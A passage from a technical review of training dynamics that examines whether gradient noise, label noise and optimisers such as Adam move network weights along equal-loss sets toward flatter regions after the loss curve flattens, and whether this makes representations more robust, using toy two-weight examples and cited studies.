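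Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, found that networks can keep changing while the loss is nearly flat and well above zero, as in a language model. They trained networks with one hidden layer to add a and b modulo 31, using all 768 training pairs at every step. In each of 20 runs, the loss varied by less than 8% between steps 4,500 and 12,000. It was a little over 2 bits per answer, compared with about 5 for guessing. The networks got every training pair right throughout this period, while their accuracy on the other pairs rose from zero to between 92% and 98%. The share of the variation in their hidden activations that depended only on a + b rose from about 2% to 12%.

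These networks were trained with weight decay and an unusual optimiser that takes steps of fixed length however small the gradient is. When the researchers used a more standard optimiser on deeper networks, the networks still generalised, but the loss fell as they did so. Whether the loss stays flat during late generalisation therefore depends partly on the training method. But full-batch training has no gradient noise, so a network can reorganise its representation without such noise while its loss is flat and positive.

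### Late language-model pre-training

A language model trained in a single pass processes new text at almost every step, so it has no small training set to memorise first. Its training loss stays close to its loss on unseen text and falls more and more slowly.

It is hard to tell from a loss curve when this decline has ended. Suppose the loss of single tokens has a standard deviation of 3 bits. The average over a batch of half a million tokens would then fluctuate by about 0.004 bits, even if the tokens were independent. If the underlying loss fell by 0.001 bits every thousand steps, these fluctuations would hide the decline for several thousand steps, although the average gradient would still be lowering the loss.

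Averaging the loss over all tokens can also hide large improvements on a few of them. Naidu and colleagues suggest that sudden progress on single skills may not be visible in a loss averaged over mixed data. For example, if a skill matters for one token in 10,000 and saves 5 bits each time, learning it lowers the average loss by only 0.0005 bits. A model whose overall loss looks flat could therefore be on early plateaus in many skills, with quiet features forming during each one.

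Gradient noise persists at a language model's loss floor, as it does in the coin example. This makes late pre-training the most plausible setting for the argument about noise. But a weak, consistent gradient also remains, and most runs add weight decay. The changes that Conklin and colleagues observed in OLMo2 could come from the noise, the weak gradient or the weight decay.

### Which flat curves can be evidence for noise

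Representational change during an early plateau is poor evidence that gradient noise causes such change, because the loss is still far from its minimum and a gradient toward the solution probably remains. Grokking doesn't support that claim either, since it also happens in full-batch training, which has no minibatch sampling noise. Late pre-training could provide evidence, but only if researchers compare runs that differ in gradient noise and little else.

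Conklin and Smith's own experiment on CFQ is closer to grokking than to language-model pre-training, because their models trained on a fixed set of questions, each with one correct translation. The gradient noise should therefore have shrunk as the models grew more confident. Dropout could have sustained some noise, and an optimiser like Adam could have amplified what was left. Otherwise, the noise would have been fading at the stage when, according to the argument, it should start to dominate.

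## What the updates consist of once the loss is flat

In single-pass language-model training, gradient noise does not fade as the model improves, whereas it presumably did in the experiment by Conklin and Smith. The noise also partly determines the level at which the loss stops falling. But whether late updates are mostly noise depends on the batch size. Even if each update is mostly noise, thousands of them can add up to a change that is mostly due to something other than noise.

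### Noise raises the loss floor

Suppose that a loss depends on a single weight x and equals ½dx², where d is the curvature. The minimum is at x = 0, and the full gradient is dx. If every batch adds noise ξ with mean zero and variance v, one training step gives

new x = (1 − ηd) · x − ηξ

The first term brings the weight closer to the minimum, as long as ηd is between 0 and 2, and the second knocks it away again. After many steps the two effects balance, and the variance V of the weight stays the same from one step to the next:

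V = (1 − ηd)² · V + η²v

Solving this gives V = ηv / (d(2 − ηd)). The average loss is ½dV, so

excess loss = ηv / (2(2 − ηd))

With d = v = 1, the excess is about 0.026 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 0.0025 at 0.01. Lowering the rate reduces the excess, but training longer at the same rate does not. *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula to study the same problem in image generators.

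*Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much gradient noise adds to the loss of GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million weights. Each run trained for 9,000 steps and then lowered the learning rate over another 1,000, and only the final rate varied between runs. Unless that rate was very low, the final loss was close to 3.145 + 110 × final learning rate. By this formula, noise accounts for 0.066 of the loss, or about 2%, at a rate of 0.0006, the rate before the decay. (Losses use natural logarithms, so one unit is 1.44 bits.) This may be a slight underestimate, because runs with a higher final rate also took larger steps, which let them make more progress.

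A loss curve can also look nearly flat while the weights are still moving in a consistent direction. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares the loss of a language model to a steep valley with a river at the bottom. Unlike the equal-loss set, the river slopes gently downhill. At a high learning rate, noise bounces the weights between the valley's sides while a small, steady gradient moves them downstream. When the learning rate drops, the bouncing shrinks and the loss falls sharply.

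In one experiment, a GPT-2 model was trained at a constant learning rate, and its weights were saved after 20 and 25 billion tokens. Along the straight line between the two sets of weights, the loss fell and then rose again, as it would if they lay on opposite sides of a valley. When the learning rate was instead lowered over the last 5 billion tokens, the loss fell smoothly along the line.

### Next tokens as random labels

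An uneven version of the coin example shows how large the gradient noise is at a language model's loss floor. Suppose that after some passage one token follows with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3, and that the model predicts exactly these probabilities. Let the weight be the log-odds of the first token. Its gradient is −0.3 when the first token comes and +0.7 when the second does. The mean is 0.7 × (−0.3) + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0, and the variance is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

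The curvature of the loss here is p(1 − p), which is also 0.21. The match is no coincidence. A model's probabilities for all possible next tokens y add up to 1 whatever its weights are, so every second derivative of that sum is zero. Written in terms of the loss ℓ = −log p(y), this becomes

0 = Σ_y p(y) · (g_k g_l − h_kl)

where g_k and g_l are the derivatives of ℓ with respect to weights k and l, and h_kl is its second derivative. *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) gives the proof in a few lines. If the model's probabilities are the true ones, the mean gradient is zero, so the average of g_k g_l is the covariance of the noise from one token. The average of h_kl is the corresponding entry of the Hessian. For a batch of B independent tokens, then,

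noise covariance = H / B

Label noise is randomness in the training targets. Some researchers add it on purpose, but ordinary text already contains it.

When each training example has one fixed label, by contrast, the noise fades as the network grows more confident. *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* (Zhang, Yang and Tu, 2026) points out that a network with fixed labels could match its data perfectly only with infinite weights, so the equality cannot hold exactly at any solution that training reaches. A language model would approach this situation if it read the same text many times and memorised which token follows each passage.

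### Noise is stronger in some directions than in others

Since the noise covariance follows the Hessian, noise is strongest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply and vanishes along the equal-loss set. For example, a rotation that leaves all of a transformer's outputs unchanged also leaves the loss on every token unchanged, so no batch gradient has a component in that direction. Noise can therefore move the weights along the set only indirectly.

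With plain gradient steps and a low learning rate, the excess loss in one direction is about ηv/4. Using the equality to replace v with d/B and summing over all directions gives η · tr(H) / (4B). The part of the loss floor that comes from noise is therefore proportional to the sharpness, tr(H).

Wen and colleagues trace the steepness to uncertainty about the next token. In their toy language, each city has its own distribution of residents' names. They prove that at the optimum, the sharpness of a city's part of the loss equals the probability that two residents picked at random have different names. This probability is zero where everyone is called Ken and 0.42 where 70% have one name and 30% another. They also trained GPT-2 on sentences that name a resident of each city. Lowering the learning rate helped more for cities with more varied names (a rank correlation of 0.39), as expected if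 uncertain predictions account for most of the loss due to noise.

No real model predicts perfectly, so the equality is at best approximate. *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics* (2020) reports a noise covariance close to H/B in a small network trained on handwritten digits. Zhang and colleagues also found more noise in steeper directions in their image classifiers, but with the usual logarithmic loss, the noise fell off faster than the curvature. Within a layer, the noise was proportional to the curvature raised to a power between 1 and 2. With a power of 2, a direction with a tenth of the curvature would have a hundredth of the noise.

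The noise need not be Gaussian either. In the two-token example it takes only two values. Averaging over a large batch usually brings the noise closer to Gaussian, except for rare tokens. A token that occurs once in a million appears in only about 40% of batches of half a million tokens, so weights that matter mainly for this token get a tiny push in most steps and a much larger push in the opposite direction in the others. Wen and colleagues cite earlier measurements of language models in which extreme values were more common than under a Gaussian distribution. The comparison with Gaussian noise that Conklin and Smith took from Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby is therefore only rough.

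### How the noise compares with the full gradient

The usual measure of gradient noise is the gradient noise scale:

noise scale = tr(Σ) / |G|²

The noise scale is tr(Σ)/|G|², where Σ is the covariance of the gradients of single examples and |G|² is the squared length of the full gradient. The noise in a batch of size B has an average squared length of tr(Σ)/B, so the noise scale divided by B is the ratio of the noise's average squared length to the full gradient's squared length. The two are equal when B equals the noise scale.

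The noise can be measured without computing the full gradient. When several processors share a batch, each one computes a gradient on its own part. These partial gradients are noisier than their average and therefore longer, and the difference in length shows how much of each gradient is noise. Aach and colleagues used this method in 178 training runs of language models with 22 million to 1 billion weights. The noise scale rose as the loss fell, and in well-tuned runs it ended between about 0.5 and 1 million tokens. At that stage, the squared length of the noise is four to eight times that of the full gradient in a batch of 131,000 tokens, and a quarter to a half of it in a batch of 2.1 million tokens.

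The full gradient can be large even after the model has stopped improving. In the example with one weight, once the weight has settled into its fluctuations, the average square of the full gradient is ηd/(2 − ηd) times the variance of the noise, so the two are equal when ηd = 1. This gradient only reverses the effect of earlier noise. The formula also helps explain why the measured noise scale depends on the learning rate. A lower rate keeps the weight closer to its minimum, where the full gradient is smaller, so the noise scale is higher. In one comparison by Aach and colleagues, the noise scale differed by nearly a factor of ten between learning rates.

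In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested more directly how much noise hampers training. They took checkpoints of two OLMo language models, with 1 and 7 billion weights, and continued training each for 2 billion tokens with batches of different sizes. They looked for the critical batch size, the largest one that did not lead to a higher loss. It rose quickly early in training and levelled off at about 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. The noise scale was several orders of magnitude lower, and in the larger model it also changed differently over training.

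The noise scale predicts the critical batch size only if training uses plain gradient steps and the loss curves equally in all directions. Language models meet neither condition. Most of the full gradient's length may come from the steep directions, where it reverses earlier noise. In the gentle directions, where the model can improve, the gradient may still be very weak compared with the noise.

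Other work makes this plausible. Song, Ahn and Yun (2025), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, start from the finding that gradients lie mostly in a few of the steepest directions. According to Wen and colleagues, they found that training slows down when each update keeps only that part of the gradient. The smaller part, in the gentler directions, must therefore matter a great deal. The premise that late updates are mostly noise may be true of the part that produces lasting change but not of the gradient as a whole.

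### Other causes of late change

Some of the full gradient always remains late in training, and most training methods add other influences, such as weight decay. Weight decay does not depend on the batch, so it leaves the noise covariance at any given weights unchanged, as *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* (2021) notes, but it affects where the weights settle. In a network with fixed labels, it keeps the weights from growing large enough to make every prediction certain, so the gradients continue to differ between examples. According to *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD* (2021), noise in such a network persists even at the best possible weights. If Conklin and Smith used weight decay, it could have preserved some noise in their models too.

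Dropout removes a random set of activations at each step, which adds noise even when every batch contains all the data. It also changes the average loss, so its push toward robustness comes from a steady gradient rather than from the noise.

Learning-rate decay shortens all steps, so the weights bounce less and move toward the bottom of the valley. This may change the network's representations as well as its loss. In the runs of Aach and colleagues, the learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak. By the formula for the excess loss, the contribution of noise would also fall to roughly a tenth if the weights had time to settle. A change that appears late in such a run may therefore come from weaker noise.

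### How small steady pushes add up

The share of noise in a single update is a poor guide to what causes a change over thousands of updates. If a weight receives a steady push of size m at every step, it moves n · m in n steps. Independent random pushes of typical size s largely cancel, so they move it only about √n · s. The steady push overtakes them after (s/m)² steps, which is 10,000 steps if it is a hundred times smaller than the random ones. In a run of 38,000 steps, a steady push about 0.5% the size of the random ones is enough to match their total effect.

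Noise is easy to see over short periods. *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2023) compared how small language models trained on children's stories continued the same opening at consecutive checkpoints. The continuations differed, even though the models always output the most probable next token.

Yet a model can learn a consistent signal despite a great deal of noise. Peng and Jin (2025), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, trained GPT-2 on data in which half of the target tokens were random. Training failed at the usual batch size but worked with batches twelve times as large, and the loss on clean text rose only from 2.87 to 3.59. Even a perfect learner would show most of that rise, because a model that has correctly learned that half of its targets are random gives each real token about half the probability it otherwise would, which adds about ln 2, or 0.69, to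 the loss.

Varying the learning rate is another way to tell steady movement from random movement. Under a steady gradient, 1,000 steps at a rate of 0.0012 move the weights as far as 2,000 steps at 0.0006. Under random pushes, the 1,000 larger steps would move them about 1.4 times as far as the 2,000 smaller ones. Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 at rates of 0.0003, 0.0006 and 0.0012, always finishing at 0.0006, and found that the loss depended almost entirely on the sum of the learning rates over all steps, as expected if the gradient is steady. The runs were short, however, and the researchers caution that noise may affect slow movement more later in training.

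The comparison between n and √n holds only if the steady push keeps its direction and nothing pulls the weights back as random movement adds up. In a direction with curvature d, the random displacement stops growing after roughly 1/(ηd) steps. Hennick and De Baerdemacker, in *Almost Bayesian*, model late training as diffusion through a porous material, in which the shape of the loss surface strongly affects how the weights spread.

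A weak steady gradient is also hard to rule out. Averaging the gradients of n batches at fixed weights leaves a random error of about s/√n, which is as large as the steady push m when n = (s/m)². Detecting the push therefore takes about as many batches as it takes for the push to move the weights as far as the noise does. In single-pass training, a steady gradient could cause most of the change over an entire run, yet detecting it could require processing about as much text as the run itself. With a fixed training set, the full gradient can be computed exactly. Conklin and Smith could have done this for their CFQ models by running each model once through its 100,000 training questions.

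## How gradient noise moves weights without changing the loss

Conklin and Smith do not explain how random updates could steadily make a network more robust. At a language model's loss floor, gradient noise pushes the weights in a direction almost perpendicular to the equal-loss set. Even so, noise that averages to zero can make the weights drift along the set toward flatter regions. Several teams have proved this for plain gradient steps with noisy targets. But the drift is slow, and random batches alone do not cause it in a network that fits every training example exactly.

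### Two weights and a noisy target

The one-unit network is simple enough to follow the drift exactly. Call its weights a and b, so that its output is abx, and let the correct output be x. If every input is 1, the loss is ½(ab − 1)². The equal-loss set is the curve ab = 1, and the sharpness is a² + b². (The factor ½ makes these values half as large as the earlier ones.)

Now add a random error of +1 or −1 to the target at every step, so that the target is 2 half of the time and 0 the other half. The best prediction is still 1. If r is the output minus the noisy target, a gradient step gives

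new a = a − ηrb

new b = b − ηra

Squaring both lines and subtracting the second from the first cancels the terms in 2ηrab and leaves

(new a)² − (new b)² = (a² − b²) · (1 − η²r²)

This identity is exact. r appears in it only as r², so with small steps, errors of either sign shrink the imbalance a² − b².

Suppose that training starts at a = 4 and b = 0.25 with a learning rate of 0.01. Since r² is close to 1 on average, each step removes about 0.01% of the imbalance, which halves every 6,900 steps or so. If ab stays at 1, the weights move as follows:

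| Steps | a | b | Imbalance | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0.25 | 15.94 | 16.06 |
| 6,900 | 2.84 | 0.35 | 7.97 | 8.22 |
| 13,900 | 2.05 | 0.49 | 3.98 | 4.46 |
| 20,800 | 1.55 | 0.64 | 1.99 | 2.82 |
| 34,700 | 1.13 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 2.06 |

At the starting point, an error of 1 changes b by 0.04 but a by only 0.0025. Errors of random sign leave the average of b unchanged, but they raise the average of b² by 0.04², or 0.0016, per step and hardly affect a². The gradient then pulls the product back toward 1, lowering a² and b² by equal amounts. As a result, b² ends almost where it began, and a² ends about 0.0016 lower.

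The product fluctuates around 1. The formula for a noisy weight near its minimum gives a standard deviation of about 0.3 at first and 0.1 near the end. These fluctuations add 0.044 to the average loss at the start and 0.005 at the end, on top of the 0.5 from the noisy targets. The average loss therefore falls by about 7% while the sharpness falls by almost 90%. Since the loss initially varies by about 0.3 from one step to the next, a plot of the loss at each step would look flat.

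Without the random error, r is zero everywhere on the curve ab = 1, so the weights stay at (4, 0.25). Varying the inputs doesn't move them either, because the residual for an input x is then (ab − 1)x, which is zero for every x, so every batch gives a gradient of zero.

### Why the drift leads to flatter regions

In any valley whose walls are steeper in some places than in others, gradient noise causes the weights to drift along the floor toward the gentler walls. Let s be the position along the floor and u the distance from it. Close to the floor, the loss is about ½h(s)u², where h(s) is the curvature of the walls at s. Its slope along the valley is ½h′(s)u². Because this slope depends on u², it has the same sign on both sides of the floor, and gradient descent moves the weights toward lower curvature from either side. Noise keeps pushing the weights off the floor, so the gradient keeps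 moving them in that direction.

With label noise of variance σ², the noise in the gradient has variance σ²h. At a low learning rate, the average of u² is then ησ²/2, and each step moves the weights along the valley by about

−η · ½h′(s) · ησ²/2 = −(η²σ²/4) · h′(s)

Reaching the floor takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η, while moving a fixed distance along it takes a number proportional to 1/η². In η², one factor comes from the step length and the other from the size of the fluctuations. At a learning rate of 0.01, 1/η is 100 and 1/η² is 10,000.

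In many dimensions, the trace of the Hessian replaces h, and averaging over a batch of B examples divides the drift by B. The drift then moves the weights down the gradient of ησ² · tr(H) / (4B). The noise adds this amount to the average loss, so the weights are descending a loss that includes the effect of their own fluctuations.

### From a local result to a limiting flow

Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019) started this line of work with *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*. They considered smooth networks of any architecture, trained with squared error and fresh random noise added to the target at every step. They proved that a weight setting that fits all the data attracts the weights only if it is a local minimum of sharpness within the equal-loss set.

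In one experiment, a two-layer network was trained to fit a curve through a few points. Without label noise, the network stopped changing once it fitted the points, and its curve was about 5.2 units long. With label noise, it also fitted the points quickly, but the curve then shortened to about 4.3 units over a much longer period. The theorem does not strictly cover this network, because its units have a kink in their response, but training went through the two phases the theorem predicts.

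However, the proof was local. According to Li and colleagues, it covers a number of steps proportional to 1/η^1.6, where η is the learning rate, and the sharpness falls over those steps by an amount proportional to η^0.4. This change is negligible when the learning rate is very small.

Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, joined many such local stretches together to prove that training with label noise comes close to a point where the gradient of a modified loss vanishes. The modified loss is the original plus a penalty multiplied by ησ²/B. For small learning rates, the penalty is a quarter of the trace of the Hessian. At larger learning rates, it depends more on the most sharply curved directions, and close to the limit of stability it depends almost entirely on the largest eigenvalue.

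They also tested the effect on ResNet18, an 18-layer network that sorted photographs into ten classes. They started from two sets of weights that classified every training image correctly but reached only 76% and 48% accuracy on new images, then trained further while randomly changing 20% of the labels at each step. The trace of the Hessian fell and accuracy on new images rose. Accuracy matched that of ordinary training from random weights when they started at 76%, and came within one percentage point of it when they started at 48%.

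This is good evidence that label noise can improve a poor solution in a realistic network. But changing the labels also changed the loss, because fully confident predictions no longer minimized it. That change alone would have moved the networks away from their starting weights, so not all of the improvement came from drift among weights with equal loss.

Li and colleagues then described the whole path. They assume that the equal-loss set is smooth, that the loss curves upward in the same number of directions everywhere on it, and that small noiseless steps from any nearby point lead back to it. They let the learning rate η shrink toward zero while the number of steps grows as 1/η². In this limit, the weights stay on the set. Noise across the set makes them drift along it, and any noise along the set also makes them wander randomly.

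When the noise covariance is c times the Hessian, as with label noise, no such component exists. Only the drift remains:

dY/dt = −¼ · P∇tr(cH)

Here Y is the position on the set, P keeps only the part of the gradient that lies along the set, and one unit of time t is 1/η² steps. For the two-weight network with c = 1, the imbalance under this equation shrinks by a fraction η² per step, matching the exact identity.

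Other kinds of noise can favour different places than label noise does. Noise of equal strength in every direction causes a drift that lowers the sum of the logarithms of the nonzero curvatures. Suppose the walls have curvatures of 100 and 1 in one place and 10 and 10 in another. Label noise favours the second place because it lowers the sum of the curvatures, which is 101 in the first place and 20 in the second. Noise of equal strength in every direction favours neither, because theurvatures multiply to 100 in both places and the sums of their logarithms are therefore equal. Damian and colleagues construct a case in which batch noise drives the weights around a cycle forever, so the drift in that case does not lower any fixed measure of sharpness.

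Label noise can greatly improve generalisation. Li and colleagues analysed a model that predicts a number from d inputs, of which only κ matter. The model represents each input's effect as u² − v², where u and v are trainable weights. The number of examples needed to find the relevant inputs is proportional to κ · ln d when training with label noise, but to d when training without noise from large initial weights. With 10,000 inputs of which 50 matter, κ · ln d is about 460.

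In *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization*, Gatmiry, Li and colleagues (2024) showed that the drift can also make every hidden unit give the same response to any given training input. The whole layer then carries no more information about these inputs than a single unit. The result applies to two-layer networks with fixed output weights and certain smooth activation functions, such as x³ + x. If the training inputs are linearly independent, label noise leads these networks to the flattest of all solutions that fit the training data perfectly, and the units respond identically there. Linear independence requires at least as many input dimensions as training examples, so the result doesn't cover language models. In a simulation with more examples than dimensions, the units instead gathered into a few groups.

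### Batch noise without label noise

All of these results require targets that the network cannot predict exactly. *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection* (Shalova, Schlichting and Peletier, 2024) compares several kinds of noise in networks that can fit their data perfectly. Label noise moves the weights along the equal-loss set in about 1/(η²σ²) steps. Ordinary batch noise causes no movement on this timescale, because it vanishes once every example has zero loss.

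Dropout and DropConnect, which removes individual weights, work faster than label noise because they change the average loss. They take about 1/(ησ²) steps. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a 10% chance of removal, this is roughly 900 steps, compared with 10,000 for label noise of variance 1.

This is a problem for the argument in its original setting, because Conklin and Smith used targets without label noise. Batch noise could have caused some drift before it became too weak. If the models used dropout, it probably caused much faster drift within the equal-loss set.

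Gradient noise can also die out when every step uses fresh data. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) analyses networks that learn a fixed linear rule from new random examples. The noise related to each part of the rule peaks before the network has fully learned that part, then falls to zero. The network eventually settles where it would have without gradient noise. If the labels are noisy, it keeps fluctuating around the solution. Single-pass training of a language model falls under the label-noise case, because its next-token targets act as label noise.

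### Balance between layers

*Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the drift using symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave the loss on every example unchanged, such as doubling a and halving b. Transformers have similar symmetries because their attention scores depend on the product of two weight matrices.

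If steps are very small and free of noise, the imbalance a² − b² stays at its starting value throughout training. Noise removes this dependence on the starting point. Random pushes increase the squared size of the weights they act on, so the layer with the noisier gradient grows relative to the other. The drift stops when the noise in the two layers balances. Ziyin and colleagues prove that, except in special cases, each family of equivalent weight settings has exactly one such balance point, though it may lie at infinity. They call it a noise equilibrium.

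In the two-weight example, the gradient noise is proportional to b² for a and to a² for b. The two balance when a² = b², which is also the flattest point. But noise can also move the weights to a sharper point. Suppose the hidden unit also feeds a second output through a third weight c. The first output has an exact target of 1, and the second has a target of 0 plus a random error. At a = b = 1 and c = 0, the sharpness is b² + 2a² = 3. At this point, the noise pushes only c. Whenever c is not zero, the gradient reduces a, which shrinks the second output, and b grows to keep ab at 1. When a has fallen to ½ and b has risen to 2, the sharpness is 4.5.

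In this example, the noise reduces curvature in the one direction where it acts and raises it elsewhere. Ziyin and colleagues found that two-layer linear networks ended up flatter on some datasets and sharper on others. They conclude that noisy training has no general bias toward flat solutions.

The label-noise theorems still hold because they assume that the noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian, which means the balance point is always the flattest member of its family. Both theories therefore predict that a language model whose predicted probabilities are close to the true ones will drift toward lower sharpness, at least with plain gradient steps. This prediction is weaker when the model's probabilities are less accurate.

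Ziyin and colleagues also examined hidden activations in a two-layer network trained to reproduce 40 random inputs, with extra noise in the targets and the most in the first one. After 10,000 steps with random batches, the covariance of the hidden layer's inputs agreed well with the balance condition. Full-batch training produced a very different pattern. These results support the claim that gradient noise can determine a representation, although they did not test whether the representation was more robust.

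### Collapse toward simpler networks

Noise can also remove parts of a network. If a hidden unit outputs zero for an input of zero, and all the weights into and out of it are zero, those weights have zero gradient on every batch, so training never changes them. Similarly, two units with identical weights receive identical updates and stay identical. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) shows that noise can attract weights toward such states.

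Gradient noise can drive weights toward zero because it weakens as they get smaller, so it effectively multiplies them by random factors. For example, if each step multiplies a weight by either 1.6 or 0.5 with equal probability, its average across runs grows by 5% per step, but one step of each kind shrinks it to 0.8 of its original size. In almost every run the weight eventually approaches zero, while a few runs with enormous values keep the average growing.

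For a single weight θ near zero, Chen and colleagues give the condition for attraction as

L″(0) + ½D″(0) > 0

where L is the loss and D is the strength of the noise, which is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. With enough noise, the condition can hold even where the loss curves downward, at a point that noiseless training would leave.

Chen and colleagues also found vanishing and duplicate units in trained deep networks. This kind of collapse simplifies a representation but can raise the training loss, so it differs from drift along the set of weights with equal loss. It also doesn't necessarily make the remaining units more robust.

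### Drift without a direction

Neuroscientists who track the same neurons for weeks have found that the neurons' responses to a stimulus can change while the animal's behaviour stays the same. They call this representational drift. *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (Pashakhanloo, 2025) also uses the term for artificial networks, to mean any long-term change in representations after the loss or behaviour has become steady.

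In one simulation, a network learned to compress 50 inputs into 30 outputs and then kept training on new samples. It continued to select the right information, and the average length of its output vectors did not change. But its response to any given input grew less and less like its earlier one. The whole set of representations was slowly rotating, which left them equally easy to tell apart.

The noise came from parts of the input that the network had learned to ignore. At the solution, an input caused an update only if it contained both relevant and irrelevant parts, because each update contained a product of the two. These updates pushed the weights slightly off the solution set, and the fluctuations then made them drift randomly along it. Similar drift appeared in a linear network that reconstructs its input through a narrow hidden layer, and in a two-layer network trained on labelled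 examples.

This kind of drift fits the first two claims about late training, that representations change while the loss is steady and that noise causes the change, but it does not make the representations more robust. It might even look like compression, because rotation can change the binned entropy.

Two tests could distinguish random wandering from directed drift. The first is to continue training several copies of a network from the same checkpoint on different random batches. Under directed drift, the copies move in the same direction, as the two-weight network does regardless of the signs of its errors. If they wander, they move apart, and their average stays close to the starting point. The second test is to vary the learning rate, η. In the networks that Pashakhanloo analysed, the rate of wandering is proportional to η³, so doubling the learning rate makes it eight times as fast.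 The same change makes directed drift under label noise only four times as fast.

### Whether training lasts long enough

The theorems guarantee the drift only when the learning rate is small enough, which also makes the drift very slow. Gatmiry and colleagues plotted one simulation for ten million steps, while the language-model runs of Aach and colleagues lasted about 38,000 steps, with half a million tokens per batch. The comparison is rough because the time needed also depends on the curvature and on how far the weights have to move.

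Large batches slow the drift further. If the two-weight network averaged 100 noisy targets at each step, the imbalance would take about 690,000 steps to halve instead of 6,900. Raising the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1 would make up for this, but training from the sharp starting point would become unstable above about 0.12.

The drift's speed is proportional to η², so a tenfold cut in the learning rate slows it a hundredfold. A representational change that speeds up while the learning rate falls is therefore unlikely to come from this drift.

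On a real loss floor, any remaining slope also moves the weights. Doubling the batch size halves the drift but leaves the slope unchanged, so with large batches even a very weak steady gradient can outweigh the drift.

### Drift under Adam

Most language models are trained with Adam or AdamW, which rescale each step, so the 1/η² timescale for plain gradient steps does not directly apply to them. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (Li, Wen and Lyu, 2025) proves that weights trained with Adam also drift along the equal-loss set over a number of steps proportional to 1/η², but under narrower conditions and toward different points on that set.

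Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. Under label noise, this size is proportional to the square root of the curvature along that weight. The drift then lowers the sum of these square roots instead of the sum of the curvatures. Suppose two weights have curvatures of 5 and 0 at one point and 2 and 2 at another. The sums are 5 and 4, so plain gradient steps favour the second point. The sums of the square roots are 2.24 and 2.83, so Adam favours the first.

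This preference can help or hurt. In a test with 10,000 inputs of which 50 mattered, Adam found the right solution from about 420 examples, while plain gradient steps improved more gradually as the number of examples grew. On a matrix factorization task, Adam lowered its own measure of sharpness, but the trace of the Hessian stayed high and the error on new data was higher than with plain gradient steps. So training with Adam may not make a model more robust to equal random changes in all weights, even when the noise works as the theory predicts.

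With Adam too, the drift lowers a quantity proportional to the loss that noise adds. In the GPT-2 runs of Liu and colleagues, noise added about 0.066 to the loss at a learning rate of 0.0006. If the theory applies there, a drift that halved Adam's measure of sharpness would lower the loss by about 0.033, or 1%. A long run at a constant learning rate could show a fall of this size, but the fall would look the same as ordinary learning.

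The proof for Adam also assumes that the optimizer's record of recent gradients changes as slowly as the weights drift. With a common setting, the record covers about 1,000 steps, while the drift takes on the order of 1/η² steps, or a million at a learning rate η of 0.001. Li, Wen and Lyu also leave out the weight decay that AdamW applies.

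## Whether tolerance of weight noise makes representations robust

With noisy targets and plain gradient steps, gradient noise can lead a network to weights that tolerate small random changes. Conklin and Smith's fourth premise is that this tolerance makes the network's representations robust. Tolerance of weight noise does not guarantee robust representations, since the flat setting of the one-unit network tolerates weight noise better than the sharp one but tolerates activation noise worse.

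A network can also be robust to input noise, meaning its output changes little when noise alters its input, for instance when random words replace some of the words in a text.

### Three kinds of noise in the two-weight network

Label noise moves the two-weight network from (4, 0.25) toward (1, 1). For an input of 1, the variance that each kind of noise adds to the output is:

| Noise (standard deviation) | At (4, 0.25) | At (1, 1) |
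|---|---|---|
| 0.1 on each weight | 0.161 | 0.020 |
| 10% of each weight | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.1 on the hidden activation | 0.0006 | 0.010 |
| 10% of the hidden activation | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 on the input | 0.010 | 0.010 |

Sensitivity to weight noise of fixed size falls eightfold, but sensitivity to activation noise of fixed size rises sixteenfold, because the second weight now multiplies any error in the hidden activation by 1 instead of 0.25. The activation itself has shrunk from 4 to 1, so noise that scales with it has the same effect on the output as before. Input noise also has the same effect at both settings, because its effect depends only on the product ab.

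The drift could also have improved robustness to activation noise. If the weights had started at (0.25, 4), they would again have moved toward (1, 1), but the variance due to activation noise of fixed size would have fallen from 0.16 to 0.01. Whether the drift makes this network more or less robust to activation noise depends on which weight was larger at the start.

The kind of noise that matters depends on its source. Rounding a floating-point number causes an error roughly proportional to the number, and dropout removes an activation entirely, so both are closer to proportional noise. Under proportional noise, the drift in the two-weight network neither helps nor harms the representation.

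### How weight noise reaches the activations

In a larger network, suppose that a layer multiplies its input activations h by a weight matrix W. If every weight in W receives an independent error with standard deviation s, every entry of the product Wh receives an error with standard deviation s · |h|, where |h| is the length of h. For any single input, the later layers therefore receive activation noise. When the errors are small, the variance they add to a single output is

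s² · |h|² · |g|²

where g lists how fast the output changes with each entry of Wh.

This product can fall because the activations shrink or because the later layers become less sensitive to them. Only lower sensitivity makes the network more robust to activation noise of fixed size. In the two-weight network, the activation shrank and the sensitivity rose.

In other networks, tolerance of weight noise and robustness to errors in the activations improve together. Suppose that two hidden units have activations of 3 and 2 for an input of 1, and that the network subtracts the second from the first to give an output of 1. Errors of 0.1 in all four weights add a variance of about 0.15 to the output, and errors of 10% in the activations add 0.13. If a single unit with an activation of 1 and an output weight of 1 produces the same output, these figures fall to 0.02 and 0.01. Here tolerance of weight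 noise favours a more robust representation because it discourages large activations that cancel.

### Which representations tolerate weight noise

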